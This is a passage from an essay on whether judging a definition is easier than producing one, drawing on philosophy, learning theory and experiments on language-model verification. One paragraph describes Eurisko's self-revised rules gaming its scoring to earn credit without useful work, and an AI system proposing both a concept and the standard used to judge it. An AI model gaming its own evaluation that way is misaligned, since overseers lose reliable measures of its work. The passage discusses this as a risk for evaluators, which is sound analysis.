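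The philosopher Peter Geach attacked the principle in 1966, calling it the Socratic fallacy. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and a set of examples may explain a term better than a formal definition. He also described when a discussion of definitions can make progress. People who broadly agree on which things a term applies to can look for a criterion that fits, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to judge examples. If they agree on neither, they can't even tell whether they mean the same thing by the term.

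Scholars still dispute whether Socrates held the principle. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argue that he demanded a definition only from people who claim to judge in general, so someone without one could still know a few clear cases. Wolfsdorf replies that the critic in the *Hippias Major* objects to ordinary judgements about speeches. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) defends the principle as a harmless consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge.

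The principle may be harmless to evaluators too, if knowledge is as demanding as Plato thought. An evaluator needs correct verdicts, but doesn't need to know, in that sense, that they are correct. Wolfsdorf points out that when Socrates refuses to escape from prison, he strongly believes that escaping would be unjust but doesn't claim to know it. If that belief is correct, it is enough to refute a definition of justice that permits the escape.

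### Sorting without stating the rule

Most philosophers now answer Meno by separating the ability to sort cases from the ability to state the rule that the sorting follows. C. H. Langford explained the difference in an essay for *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*, edited by Schilpp (1942). He suggested that knowing what a chair is means being able to recognise chairs and tell them from other things. A child can learn to pick out squares from examples without having the concept of four. Everything the child picks out will have four sides, and wouldn't look square otherwise, but the child need not notice that there are four.

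Adults are in the same position with cubes. They recognise dice and sugar lumps instantly, but many have to count when asked how many edges a cube has. Langford argued that because they have to count to get to twelve, having twelve edges can't have been part of their idea of a cube, even though they would never have called something with eleven edges a cube.

Suppose someone proposes that a cube is a solid with twelve edges of equal length. An evaluator who has never thought about edges can count them on a sugar lump and find that the definition fits. If they then see a regular octahedron, which looks like two square pyramids stuck together at the base, they can tell at a glance that it isn't a cube. But it also has twelve equal edges, so the evaluator can reject the definition without being able to say what a cube is.

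Because of the proposal, the evaluator knew to look for other solids with twelve equal edges. Someone defining a cube from scratch can sort solids just as well, but has to work out which of their many features matter. The evaluator's advantage is limited, though, because they still had to come across the octahedron. If they had looked only at sugar lumps and shoeboxes, they might have accepted the definition.

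### Why a correct definition can be informative

It is puzzling that a correct definition can teach people anything about a concept they already have. This puzzle is called the paradox of analysis, and the best-known exchange on it is in Schilpp's volume. As Langford states it, an analysis is trivial if its two sides mean the same, and incorrect if they don't. In his reply, G. E. Moore gave the example "To be a brother is the same thing as to be a male sibling". If that is true, it seems to be the same statement as "To be a brother is the same thing as to be a brother", yet nobody would call the second an analysis.

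Meno's argument implies that evaluators could never recognise a correct definition unless they already had it, whereas the paradox of analysis implies that anyone who understood the term would recognise a correct definition immediately. By the paradox's reasoning, a definition that took a week to assess would have to be wrong.

Moore admitted that he had no clear solution. He suggested that the informative sentence must in some sense be about the words "brother" and "male sibling" as well as the concept, but couldn't see in what sense. He also gave a good reason to doubt that judging a definition is just like checking a translation, which any fluent speaker could do. Someone can learn that two expressions in an unknown language mean the same without knowing what either means, so learning that expressions match is not the same as learning something about a concept. *Problems for Linguistic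 Solutions to the Paradox of Analysis* argues that later attempts to develop Moore's suggestion also fail.

Another reply appeals to structure. The philosopher Jeffrey King holds that "male sibling" differs in meaning from "brother" because the meaning of "male sibling" has parts. He thinks the definition is still correct, because the property of being a brother is made up of those same parts, being male and being a sibling. On this view, an evaluator has to recognise how a property is put together. Balcerak Jackson (2012), in *Conceptual Analysis and Epistemic Progress*, objects that this doesn't explain why some definitions are so much harder to judge than others. Any competent speaker can see that brothers are male siblings, while a correct definition of knowledge would be a major discovery, even though the difference in structure is the same in both cases.

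David Chalmers and Frank Jackson describe a concept's meaning through the judgments a perfect reasoner would make about every scenario that reasoning alone cannot rule out. Such a reasoner could see that a correct definition of knowledge is true as surely as that knowledge is knowledge, and would presumably find producing definitions no harder than evaluating them. As Balcerak Jackson argues, the theory leaves out what makes a definition informative for everyone else, which is the work of finding evidence for it.

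In Balcerak Jackson's own answer, a proposed definition is a hypothesis that people test against their verdicts on particular cases. Having the concept enables them to give these verdicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that a person today is the same person as someone last year if there is enough continuity between their bodies. People imagine surgeons replacing parts of someone's body with parts of another body, or an accident destroying much of it, and judge whether the person survives. Balcerak Jackson thinks their verdicts fit better with the hypothesis that survival depends on psychological continuity.

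The philosopher Derek Parfit found a difficulty for the definition of personal identity as psychological continuity. Two people might both be psychologically continuous with the same earlier person. The definition implies that each of them is identical to the earlier person, and therefore that they are identical to each other, even though they are two people. Evaluators can respond by adding a condition, by looking for a different kind of definition, or even by giving up the assumption that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. They can't choose among these responses from their verdicts on cases alone. They have to weigh up which response best explains everything they believe about survival, much as scientists weigh up rival theories.

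This is the most convincing of the replies, because it explains both how people can recognise a good definition and why it takes them so long. It also fits Langford's remark that knowing what a sentence means is being able to use it whenever the occasion arises, so two expressions can mean the same without this being obvious. For example, everyone knows that a grey elephant is a grey animal but a small elephant is not a small animal, though few people have asked why. When Langford says that "a small Y" means a Y that is smaller than most Ys, people can test this on elephants, mice and houses and find that it matches the judgements they would have made anyway.

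It follows that evaluators don't already know the correct definition implicitly. Balcerak Jackson compares the idea that they do to the claim that anyone who can play chess implicitly knows the best move in every game. It also follows that an evaluator can accept a wrong definition without reasoning badly. Philosophers who accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief had many cases to support it and had not yet seen Edmund Gettier's counterexamples.

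### Concepts that people have not yet learned to sort

The answer to Meno depends on evaluators sorting cases reliably before they see the definition. Balcerak Jackson compares them to scientists who are competent with their laboratory equipment and are usually right but not infallible. The description of an imagined case leaves out most details, and one of those details may affect the verdict. Experts also disagree about some cases, though these problems matter little for cubes and small elephants.

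When a definition is meant to sharpen a vague concept, a person's verdicts on cases may rule out some definitions without settling which of the rest to choose. In Schilpp's volume, Langford imagines a layperson who readily sorts triangles into isosceles and not isosceles, but doesn't know what to say when shown an equilateral one. Langford counts both "having at least two equal sides" and "having exactly two equal sides" as correct analyses of this person's vague idea. The layperson can use their verdicts to reject "having a right angle", but not to choose between Langford's two definitions.

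Mathematicians have a reason to prefer defining an isosceles triangle as having at least two equal sides rather than exactly two, because the theorem that the angles opposite the equal sides are equal then covers equilateral triangles as well. Someone who can sort triangles correctly also needs to know what the definition will be used for to appreciate that reason. The same goes for a definition of agency or deception. Ordinary judgments about who is lying can rule out the worst definitions of deception, but several definitions may agree on all the clear cases and still differ on the AI systems they were supposed to help with.

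A new concept has no clear cases at first. The physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced the term "entropy" in 1865. Roughly, when a body absorbs heat in a process that could equally run in reverse, its entropy increases by the amount of heat divided by the body's absolute temperature. As with the invented word "raimex", there was no earlier usage that the definition could contradict. Physicists could check that the quantity was well defined, meaning that a body's entropy depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. They could also ask whether the concept was worth having.

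Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the difficulty of answering that question the "verifier gap". They also describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new concepts rather than recombining old ones. Their paper is an argument about what AI systems would need for open-ended research and reports no experiments, but it usefully distinguishes tests that are slow from tests that don't exist yet. A new drug may take years of clinical trials to evaluate, but people know what success would look like. With a new concept, they may not yet have a standard for judging its value.

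They do offer a partial test. A new concept earns its place in a family of problems if

length of its definition + total length of the solutions that use it < total length of the solutions without it.

They also require that some problems become solvable with an amount of effort that was previously not enough. If a definition takes 40 words and saves five words every time someone uses the term, it saves words overall from the ninth use. An evaluator can make this calculation for problems that people already have. But Cao and Yang argue that the problems which would justify a concept may be impossible even to express until people have it, so the evaluator wouldn't know which problems to count.

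Entropy only partly supports the view that evaluating a definition is easier than producing one. Clausius could immediately use the concept to state the second law of thermodynamics in a few words, so a physicist in 1865 had some evidence that it was fruitful. But much of its value came later, when chemists used it to work out which reactions would proceed and other scientists built a theory of information around a related quantity. Nobody judging the concept in 1865 could have taken those uses into account. People can judge a new concept much more confidently if they can say in advance what it has to do, as mathematicians could with the ordered pair.

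New concepts may also change the standards people use to judge answers. Once physicists had the concept of entropy, they could reject a proposed engine because it would reduce the total entropy of an isolated system, a test nobody could have stated in those terms before. This was an improvement, but standards can also change for the worse. Cao and Yang describe Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, including those for judging which other rules were worth pursuing. Some rules came to exploit the scoring, earning credit without doing anything useful. A committee faces a similar risk if an AI system proposes a concept to replace that of deception, along with a new standard for judging it. The concept may do very well by that standard, but the committee would then have to evaluate the standard, perhaps without any settled cases to test it on.

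## Why refuting a definition is easier than certifying it

Even an evaluator with plenty of settled cases can use them more easily to reject a definition than to establish that it is right. This follows from what each verdict claims. Write T(x) for "the term applies to x" and D(x) for "x meets the definition's conditions". The proposer claims:

for every x, T(x) if and only if D(x).

Someone who rejects the definition claims:

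for some x, T(x) but not D(x), or D(x) but not T(x).

A single counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however many examples fit it. For instance, every cube fits the definition "a solid with twelve equal edges", but so does a regular octahedron, which is not a cube.

A counterexample shows that a definition fails, and others can check it without repeating the search that found it. A proof that the definition succeeds would have to settle every case, and a short proof usually can't do that.

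If there are only a few cases, an evaluator can certify a definition by checking them all, as a club secretary can check a definition of "founding member" against the register. If the term already has an exact meaning, a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a whole number is even exactly when its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, because every whole number is a multiple of ten plus its last digit, and multiples of ten are even. Such a proof isn't possible for "deception" because the term has no exact meaning.

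How hard it is to find a counterexample depends mostly on how many cases the definition gets wrong.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a definition is wrong about 1% of cases, and an evaluator picks 60 cases at random and judges all of them correctly. The chance that none of the 60 reveals the fault is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so the evaluator would accept the faulty definition more often than not. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, the evaluator needs 299 cases.

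| Share of cases the definition gets wrong | Chance that 60 random cases all miss the fault | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 29,956 |

The number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample is roughly three divided by the definition's error rate. Evaluators can therefore refute bad definitions quickly, but need many cases to catch one that is nearly right. If a definition gives 299 correct results, that is good evidence against an error rate of 1% or more, but it doesn't show that the definition has no counterexamples. A definition that is wrong about one case in a thousand would pass the same test 74% of the time.

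Evaluators think of cases of deception or take them from things they have read, rather than picking at random from all possible cases. The first ones that come to mind are probably typical, such as a swindler or a spouse hiding an affair, and the proposer probably thought of those too. If a definition is wrong about 1% of all cases but only 0.1% of the kind that evaluators tend to think of, then evaluators who checked 299 cases of that kind would find the fault only about 26% of the time. Cases can also be too alike, so sixty stories about swindlers may test the definition little more than one story would.

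A skilled evaluator can do much better than random sampling by choosing cases where the definition seems likely to fail. If the definition is wrong in one in five cases of some unusual kind, testing 14 random cases of that kind gives a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. Philosophers refute theories of personal identity this way, using a few thought experiments about surgery. But a targeted search helps much more with refuting a definition than with certifying it. When the search finds nothing, the evaluator can't calculate the remaining error rate, because nobody knows what share of the definition's errors are in the kinds of cases tested.

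The figure "1% of cases" also depends on how the cases are weighted. A company might count each conversation its AI system has with a customer as one case. A definition of deception that is wrong about 1% of this year's conversations could be wrong about far more of next year's if customers start using the system to negotiate contracts.

### Asking about a case and asking about a rule

Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to infer rules from examples, has formal versions of these tasks. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes a learner who tries to identify an unknown concept by questioning someone who knows it. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular thing is an instance of the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule and asks whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the learner gets a counterexample.

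Angluin illustrates this with poker. The learner doesn't know the rules and has to learn the concept "the first hand beats the second". In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The pair of twos is a counterexample because it fits the proposed rule but loses. A hand with no pair whose highest card is a queen, played against one whose highest card is a jack, is another because it wins without fitting the rule.

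Answering a membership query is only part of checking a claimed defect, since the person answering judges the case but doesn't have to work out what the definition implies about it. Answering "no" to an equivalence query refutes the definition, and correctly answering "yes" certifies it. Angluin also considers queries that each cover one kind of error. Subset queries are about whether everything the definition includes belongs there, and superset queries are about whether it includes everything it should.

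Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases, but perhaps unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries. As a practical substitute, the learner can test the proposed rule on random cases, as in the calculation above. Revising the rule increases the number of cases needed, because each new version is another chance to accept a bad rule. Angluin therefore allows less risk for each new version. To keep the total risk of accepting a rule with a 1% error rate below 5%, a learner can allow a 2.5% risk for the first version and halve it for each later one. The first version then needs 368 cases and each later one about 69 more than the last, so the tenth needs nearly 1,000. Each new version must be tested on fresh cases, because the proposer has already fitted it to the old ones.

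In the worst case, membership queries are of little use. Suppose things differ in 20 yes-or-no features, and a term applies to only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. A learner who asks about one combination at a time may get the answer "no" 1,048,575 times. An evaluator checking a definition that is wrong about a single combination has the same problem, because the counterexample may be the last combination they try. Refuting that definition without help can therefore take as much work as certifying a correct one.

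Angluin's results also show how useful a counterexample can be to the proposer. They concern rules made of alternatives, each a list of features that must all be present, such as "has features 1 and 4, or has features 2, 7 and 9". The learner starts with a rule that no case satisfies, and each counterexample is a case the rule wrongly excludes. The learner removes that case's features one at a time, asking each time whether the term still applies, and keeps only the features that are needed. This combination becomes a new alternative in the rule, and the learner asks for another counterexample.

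For one family of such rules, with 40 features and 21 alternatives, this method needs at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries. If equivalence queries return only "yes" or "no", without a counterexample, any method may need more than a million queries. A reviewer who rejects a definition without saying where it fails therefore gives the proposer very little help, but finding a counterexample may be a good part of the work of producing the next version.

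### Fitting a list of cases

Checking is easier than finding for one kind of evaluation, in which a definition only has to match verdicts that people have already agreed on for a list of cases. With 1,000 cases and 20 conditions, an evaluator has at most 20,000 things to look up. Finding a definition of a given form that matches the list can be much harder. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that finding one is NP-hard even for rules with just two alternatives, "has all of these features, or has all of those". If P ≠ NP, no method is quick for every list.

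Their proof uses a colouring problem, and an exam timetable shows how it works for three alternatives. Suppose a college wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Give each exam one feature, then write a list of cases:

1. For each exam, add a case that has every feature except that exam's, and say that the term applies to it.
2. For each pair of exams with a student in common, add a case that has every feature except those two, and say that the term does not apply.

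Suppose someone finds a rule with three alternatives that matches the list. The case for each exam satisfies at least one alternative, which can't require that exam's feature because the case lacks it. We can put the exam in the time slot for that alternative. If two exams with a student in common ended up in the same slot, the alternative for that slot would require neither of their features, so it would accept the case that lacks both, which the rule has to reject. So the rule provides a timetable without clashes, and a timetable without clashes provides a rule in much the same way. A quick method of finding such rules would therefore give a quick method of timetabling, which is known to be NP-hard.

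Pitt and Valiant found that allowing a rule more alternatives than it needs doesn't make finding one much easier. Even when a rule with ten alternatives matches the list, it is still hard to find a matching rule with up to 17. They also found that rules such as "it is an elephant if and only if it has at least 5 of these 12 features" are just as hard to find. Philosophers who doubt that all games share one feature may prefer a rule of this kind for terms like "game".

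The difficulty of finding a definition comes partly from insisting on a particular form. The rule "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to a list of requirements: A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D. A proposer can quickly find a rule written this way by starting with every possible requirement and crossing out each one that fails for some case to which the term applies. With 40 features there are only a few thousand requirements to consider, but hundreds might survive, and few people would call the result a definition. Proposers are supposed to find a short rule, and keeping it short can be the hard part.

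This is good evidence that evaluating a definition can be easier than producing one, but NP-hardness concerns the hardest lists, and a proposer who starts from a nearly correct definition may never face one. Checking a definition against a list is also much weaker than certifying it.

### Right before anyone can know it

A proposer can also have a correct rule before anyone has enough evidence to know that it is correct. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) studied learners that choose which cases to have judged. They distinguished the number of verdicts needed to find a good rule from the number needed to verify that it is good.

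Their simplest example is a term that applies to one unbroken stretch of a scale from 0 to 1, or to none of it. Suppose the learner wants a rule that is wrong about at most a thousandth of the scale. The learner tests random points until the term applies to one of them, which takes about ten verdicts if the stretch covers a tenth of the scale. To find each end of the stretch, the learner repeatedly halves the gap between a point inside it and a point outside. This takes about 11 more verdicts per end, so about 30 verdicts are enough in total.

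If the term applies to nothing, the learner does even better, because its default answer, the empty interval, is exactly right before it has asked any questions. But to know that the answer is right, the learner has to rule out any short stretch of the scale where the term does apply. That takes hundreds of verdicts, covering a large share of a thousand separate pieces of the scale.

The learner in this example was lucky in the default answer, but Balcan and colleagues proved something more general. For a very broad range of concepts, a learner who chooses the cases can eventually reach a given accuracy with far fewer verdicts than one who takes them at random, even where certifying that accuracy takes about as many verdicts as random testing. The learner gets to a good rule early but can't tell that it has, because how soon the advantage appears depends on the unknown concept.

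One of the published definitions of knowledge or deception may be correct even though nobody, including the philosopher who proposed it, has the evidence to show that it is.

### Evidence from someone you don't trust

A committee judging an AI system's definition can use evidence from the system itself. The system has probably examined many more cases than the committee has, though the committee may have no reason to trust it. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) models this situation. A prover proposes a rule and tries to convince a verifier that the rule is about as good as any of some permitted kind. The verifier can have random cases judged, but wants to use far fewer than it would need to find such a rule itself. Even a dishonest prover must have only a small chance of getting a bad rule accepted.

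Verifying a proposed rule is easy if some permitted rule is known to be perfect. The verifier tests the proposed rule on random cases and accepts it if it makes few errors. The number of cases needed depends on how much error the verifier will tolerate, while the number needed to find a rule also grows without limit as the permitted rules become more complex. This is the result most favourable to evaluators, though the verifier certifies only that the error rate is low.

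If no permitted rule is perfect, the verifier has the harder task of judging whether a proposed rule is the best available. A rule that is wrong about 15% of cases might be the best, or it might be poor. A committee evaluating definitions of "game" would face this problem if Wittgenstein was right that no definition fits all games. It could measure how often a definition is wrong without learning whether to keep looking for a better one.

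Sometimes the prover can answer that question with a certificate. Suppose every permitted rule for "tall" is a height cut-off, which counts everyone above a certain height as tall. The prover points out that 15% of the cases are children under 150 cm whom people call tall, and another 15% are adults over 150 cm whom people don't call tall. A cut-off that includes any of those children also includes all of those adults. The two percentages therefore prove that every cut-off is wrong about at least 15% of cases, and the verifier can confirm them with a fairly small sample. The two groups also suggest that cut-offs fail here because they ignore age.

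Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to rules with a separate cut-off for each of d groups. Finding a good rule takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d, while checking one with a prover's help takes a number roughly proportional to √d. If d is 10,000, finding a rule takes about 10,000 cases and checking one takes about 100, ignoring constants and smaller factors. But the check gives a looser guarantee, that the rule's error rate is at most about twice the lowest possible.

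They also found a family of rules for which checking a proposed rule takes about as many cases as finding one. In their proof, the term applies to everything on a long list, but each permitted rule wrongly excludes half the list. The best rule is the one whose excluded half comes up least often, so the verifier has to learn how often different items come up, and a prover can't do that for it. A committee choosing between imperfect definitions of deception may face a similar problem. The least harmful definition depends on what conversations the AI systems will have, and the committee would need to find that out for itself.

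Proposers often revise a rule many times, checking each version against data. If they keep consulting the same data while deciding what to try next, they can end up with a rule that fits only that data, so they need more of it. A learner who asks k questions in this way, such as how often the current version is wrong, needs a number of cases that grows roughly with √k, even with the best methods. Ngo and Kim (2026) showed in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that checking the result can take far fewer cases. The learner publishes the answers to all the questions along with the rule. A user can then work out every question in advance and check all the answers in a single batch, using a number of cases that grows only with the logarithm of k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14.

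Users in Ngo and Kim's scheme check the answers against cases from their own setting. If a user accepts a rule, it is very likely valid in that setting, even if the learner's data came from somewhere else. Checking saves data but not computation, because the user still has to repeat the steps of the original calculation.

Choosing the better of two rules can take even less work if two provers compete and at least one is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a verifier who asks both provers for the facts about each case. If they disagree, the verifier has one disputed fact checked independently and then believes the prover who was right. With only that one check, the verifier can pick a rule whose error rate is, say, at most 1% higher in relative terms than the better rule's. With a single prover, comparable accuracy would require checking nearly every possible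 case. However, the provers may have to do an enormous amount of computation, and the verifier learns only which rule is better. In the paper's example, the rules predict how proteins interact, and the check is an expensive laboratory experiment. For a definition, the check would have to be an authoritative verdict on a disputed case.

### What the models take for granted

These models start with a fixed set of cases and, often, a fixed list of features that rules may use. People who define deception don't have such a list, and their definition may depend on something nobody thought to record, such as whether the speaker expected to be believed. The models also have a single correct set of verdicts, whereas an explication may have several acceptable extensions.

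Learning theorists usually aim for rules that are probably approximately correct, meaning that their error rate is low with high probability. Pitt and Valiant think it unreasonable to expect a learner to classify every case correctly, because there may be "very bizarre examples of the concept that occur with low probability". A philosophical analysis has to be right about every possible case, and no amount of random testing can establish that. Approximate correctness is enough for a definition used to sort ordinary conversations, unless its rare mistakes are also the most harmful ones.

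The assumption that most clearly fails for philosophical definitions is that somebody can reliably judge the cases. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how two researchers, Lang and Baum, relied on people's judgments to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Their method chose which images to ask about, and it often chose blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7 because it needed to find the boundary between the digits. People gave very inconsistent answers about these blurs, so the attempt failed. Evaluators also look for counterexamples near the boundary of a concept, where their verdicts are likely to be least reliable.

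Even a small error rate among judges makes it hard to tell a perfect definition from a slightly flawed one in a single test. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of cases at random. In a test of 299 cases, a perfect definition will appear to have about six counterexamples, while a definition that is wrong about 1% of cases will appear to have about nine. Someone has to re-examine the apparent counterexamples, and that helps only if the second judgment is more accurate than the first.

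Angluin and colleagues studied two kinds of unreliable judge. One sometimes answers "I don't know". In one version of this model, the learner may classify those cases either way. This suits explications quite well, since someone who can't say whether an equilateral triangle is isosceles leaves the proposer free to decide. The other kind of judge sometimes gives a wrong answer and repeats it whenever anyone asks again. Learners can still identify some kinds of rule exactly, including rules made up of alternatives. But Angluin and colleagues assume that the answers to equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed rule is right, are always correct. Their learners rely on those answers to recover from wrong verdicts on individual cases.

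## What experiments show about judging definitions

A counterexample is useful only if evaluators can judge it correctly, and few experiments have tested whether they can. Researchers know much more about how language models solve and check problems with known answers, because they can count the mistakes in both the solutions and the checks.

### Problems with known answers

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps of the models' solutions and found 58% of the steps correct. Each model also marked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving.

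A model needs little checking ability to judge more steps correctly than it produces. If it gets 58 steps in 100 right and then approves all 100, it has judged 58 correctly without checking anything. It does better than that if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The weaker checkers in the study approved almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Another model accepted a general claim that the proof had established for only one value, and a proof by cases that left out a case. Evaluators make a similar mistake when they accept a definition after trying it on a few examples.

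How much checking helps depends on the problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker improves a solver's accuracy. If the solver is right half the time, and 70% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Checking an answer to those questions takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it, whereas anyone can check a Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits.

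Gains were also small for matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product, but mathematicians have known one since the 1970s. A checker can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and see whether the results match, though this shortcut helps only if the checker uses it.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one even when both take the same knowledge, because a faint memory may be enough to recognise an answer but not to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it much faster than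 the ability to recognise it.

The same gap appears with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures slightly overstate the advantage of checking, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, while a guessed score is almost never right. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy, the model gets about 68 for checking and 50 for producing.

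These results seem to conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on tests of knowledge. The likely explanation is that those tests were multiple-choice, so the solver, like the checker, only had to recognise the right answer rather than recall it, and checking added little.

Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in recognition. Models they trained on a changed fact gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A model that has learned the 2006 definition of a planet might likewise state it correctly and still approve the earlier one.

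### Choosing among attempts

Models can choose among their own attempts at creative writing, even though it has no right answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small models each wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the winner to a single unselected story more than half the time, and this share rose with the number of stories to choose from.

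Motwani and colleagues call this a generation–verification gap, but it means only that the model's choice among its own stories is better than a random one. A model could choose that well and still be unable to tell whether its best story was any good. Similarly, a model could choose the best of ten definitions of deception without being able to tell whether that definition was any good.

### Who is checking whom

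A checker's success also depends on who made the mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Mistakes by strong models were harder to catch than mistakes by weak ones. Checkers were better at recognising correct answers on easy problems, but not reliably better at catching mistakes on them. This is discouraging for a committee that has to judge definitions from a system more capable than itself.

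Lu and colleagues found that the more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Models gained least from checking their own work, and the strongest families gained almost nothing, perhaps because they had already checked their answers while solving. In 96% of their solutions, Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" before finishing.

One possible way to find a reliable evaluator is to look for a model whose judgements match its own earlier work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this agreement for ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, a model gave an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. Models usually agreed with themselves, though less often when they had to produce a whole list of examples. In another test, Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line on a football pitch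 as its example and listed several of its attributes, then said the line did not have all of them.

The models that agreed with themselves most also reproduced more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed in a separate dataset. This held between models, not between concepts within one model, and with only ten models it may not hold generally. It could happen because a model that consistently applies a wrong idea of a concept will write bad answers and then approve them.

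### Where definitions fall

In these experiments, checking is much easier than producing when the checker can apply a test, such as the rules of Sudoku, without solving the problem. Without such a test, the checker has to rely on the same knowledge as the solver. It may still do better, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling one, but the advantage is smaller and less reliable.

Someone can use a counterexample to reject a definition without being able to define the term themselves. If a definition says that games are fun for their players, they only need to see that poker is a game and that a stressed professional playing it isn't having fun. There is no similar test for confirming that a definition is correct. The evaluator has to ask what else the term might cover, just as the proposer did.

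For familiar terms, producing a definition may be easier than evaluating one, since the proposer can recite it from memory. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts. Models that defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it, for example when classifying cases. Evaluating a definition requires applying the concept, so a model that can give the textbook definition of a term may still be a poor judge of someone else's.

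*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a task closer to writing a new definition. Chen and colleagues showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task the models judged whether a single word satisfied the rule, and in the other they listed all the words that did. Both tasks were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out words that belong or includes words that don't. In one model family, the smallest model scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing.

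The models knew the rule, since they scored about 0.99 when they could express it as a short program. Reasoning before answering also nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1. But the prompt had stated the rule, so the models only had to restate it as a program, while someone defining deception has no rule to start from.

A test suite is in effect a definition of a correct program, since it sets the conditions a program must meet. Chen and colleagues gave models descriptions of programming tasks in ordinary language, and the models were fairly good at judging whether a particular program was correct, with scores between 0.74 and 0.90. Yet the test suites the models wrote were far too narrow. They accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, because the models had invented requirements that the task never stated. Of the experiments on models, this one best supports the idea that one can judge cases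 well and still be bad at writing down the conditions.

Checking definitions against a single known case can filter out many bad ones. Chen and colleagues discarded every test suite that rejected a program they knew to be correct. Before this, the suites wrongly rejected 58–92% of correct programs; the remaining suites generally rejected no more than 5%. Only 5–39% of the suites remained. However, a case that fits the definition can't show that the definition is too broad. Among the remaining suites from the weakest model, 43% were vacuous, and to catch those, the evaluator needs a program that is known to be wrong.

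Evaluators may miss definitions that are too narrow more often than ones that are too broad. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a comparison that allowed for false alarms, the models flagged lists with an added item 30 percentage points more often than clean lists. For lists with a missing item, the difference was 9 points, which could be chance. Reviewers can see an added item on the list, but they have to think of a missing one themselves. When a definition is stated as conditions, neither kind of error is visible in the text. If the proposer also supplies a list of examples, a committee that only checks those examples is unlikely to think of cases the definition leaves out.

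### Twenty concepts and thousands of counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald tested models on definitions themselves. They chose ten nouns, including "friend", "weed" and "sandwich", and ten verbs, including "to lie", "to forgive" and "to cheat". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, and another copy revised the definition to handle it. The second copy was instructed to keep to the same concept, and not to make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The next round began with the revised definition. In some chains the models were given the whole history, and in others only the current definition.

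In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts in six chains of ten rounds per concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random in 120 chains of 50 rounds each, or 6,000 rounds.

Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of the counterexamples Opus produced. The judges saw them in shuffled order, without knowing which round each came from. For each one, they could say that the definition was too broad, that it was too narrow, that it handled the case correctly, or that the case was too confused to count. Either of the first two verdicts meant accepting the counterexample.

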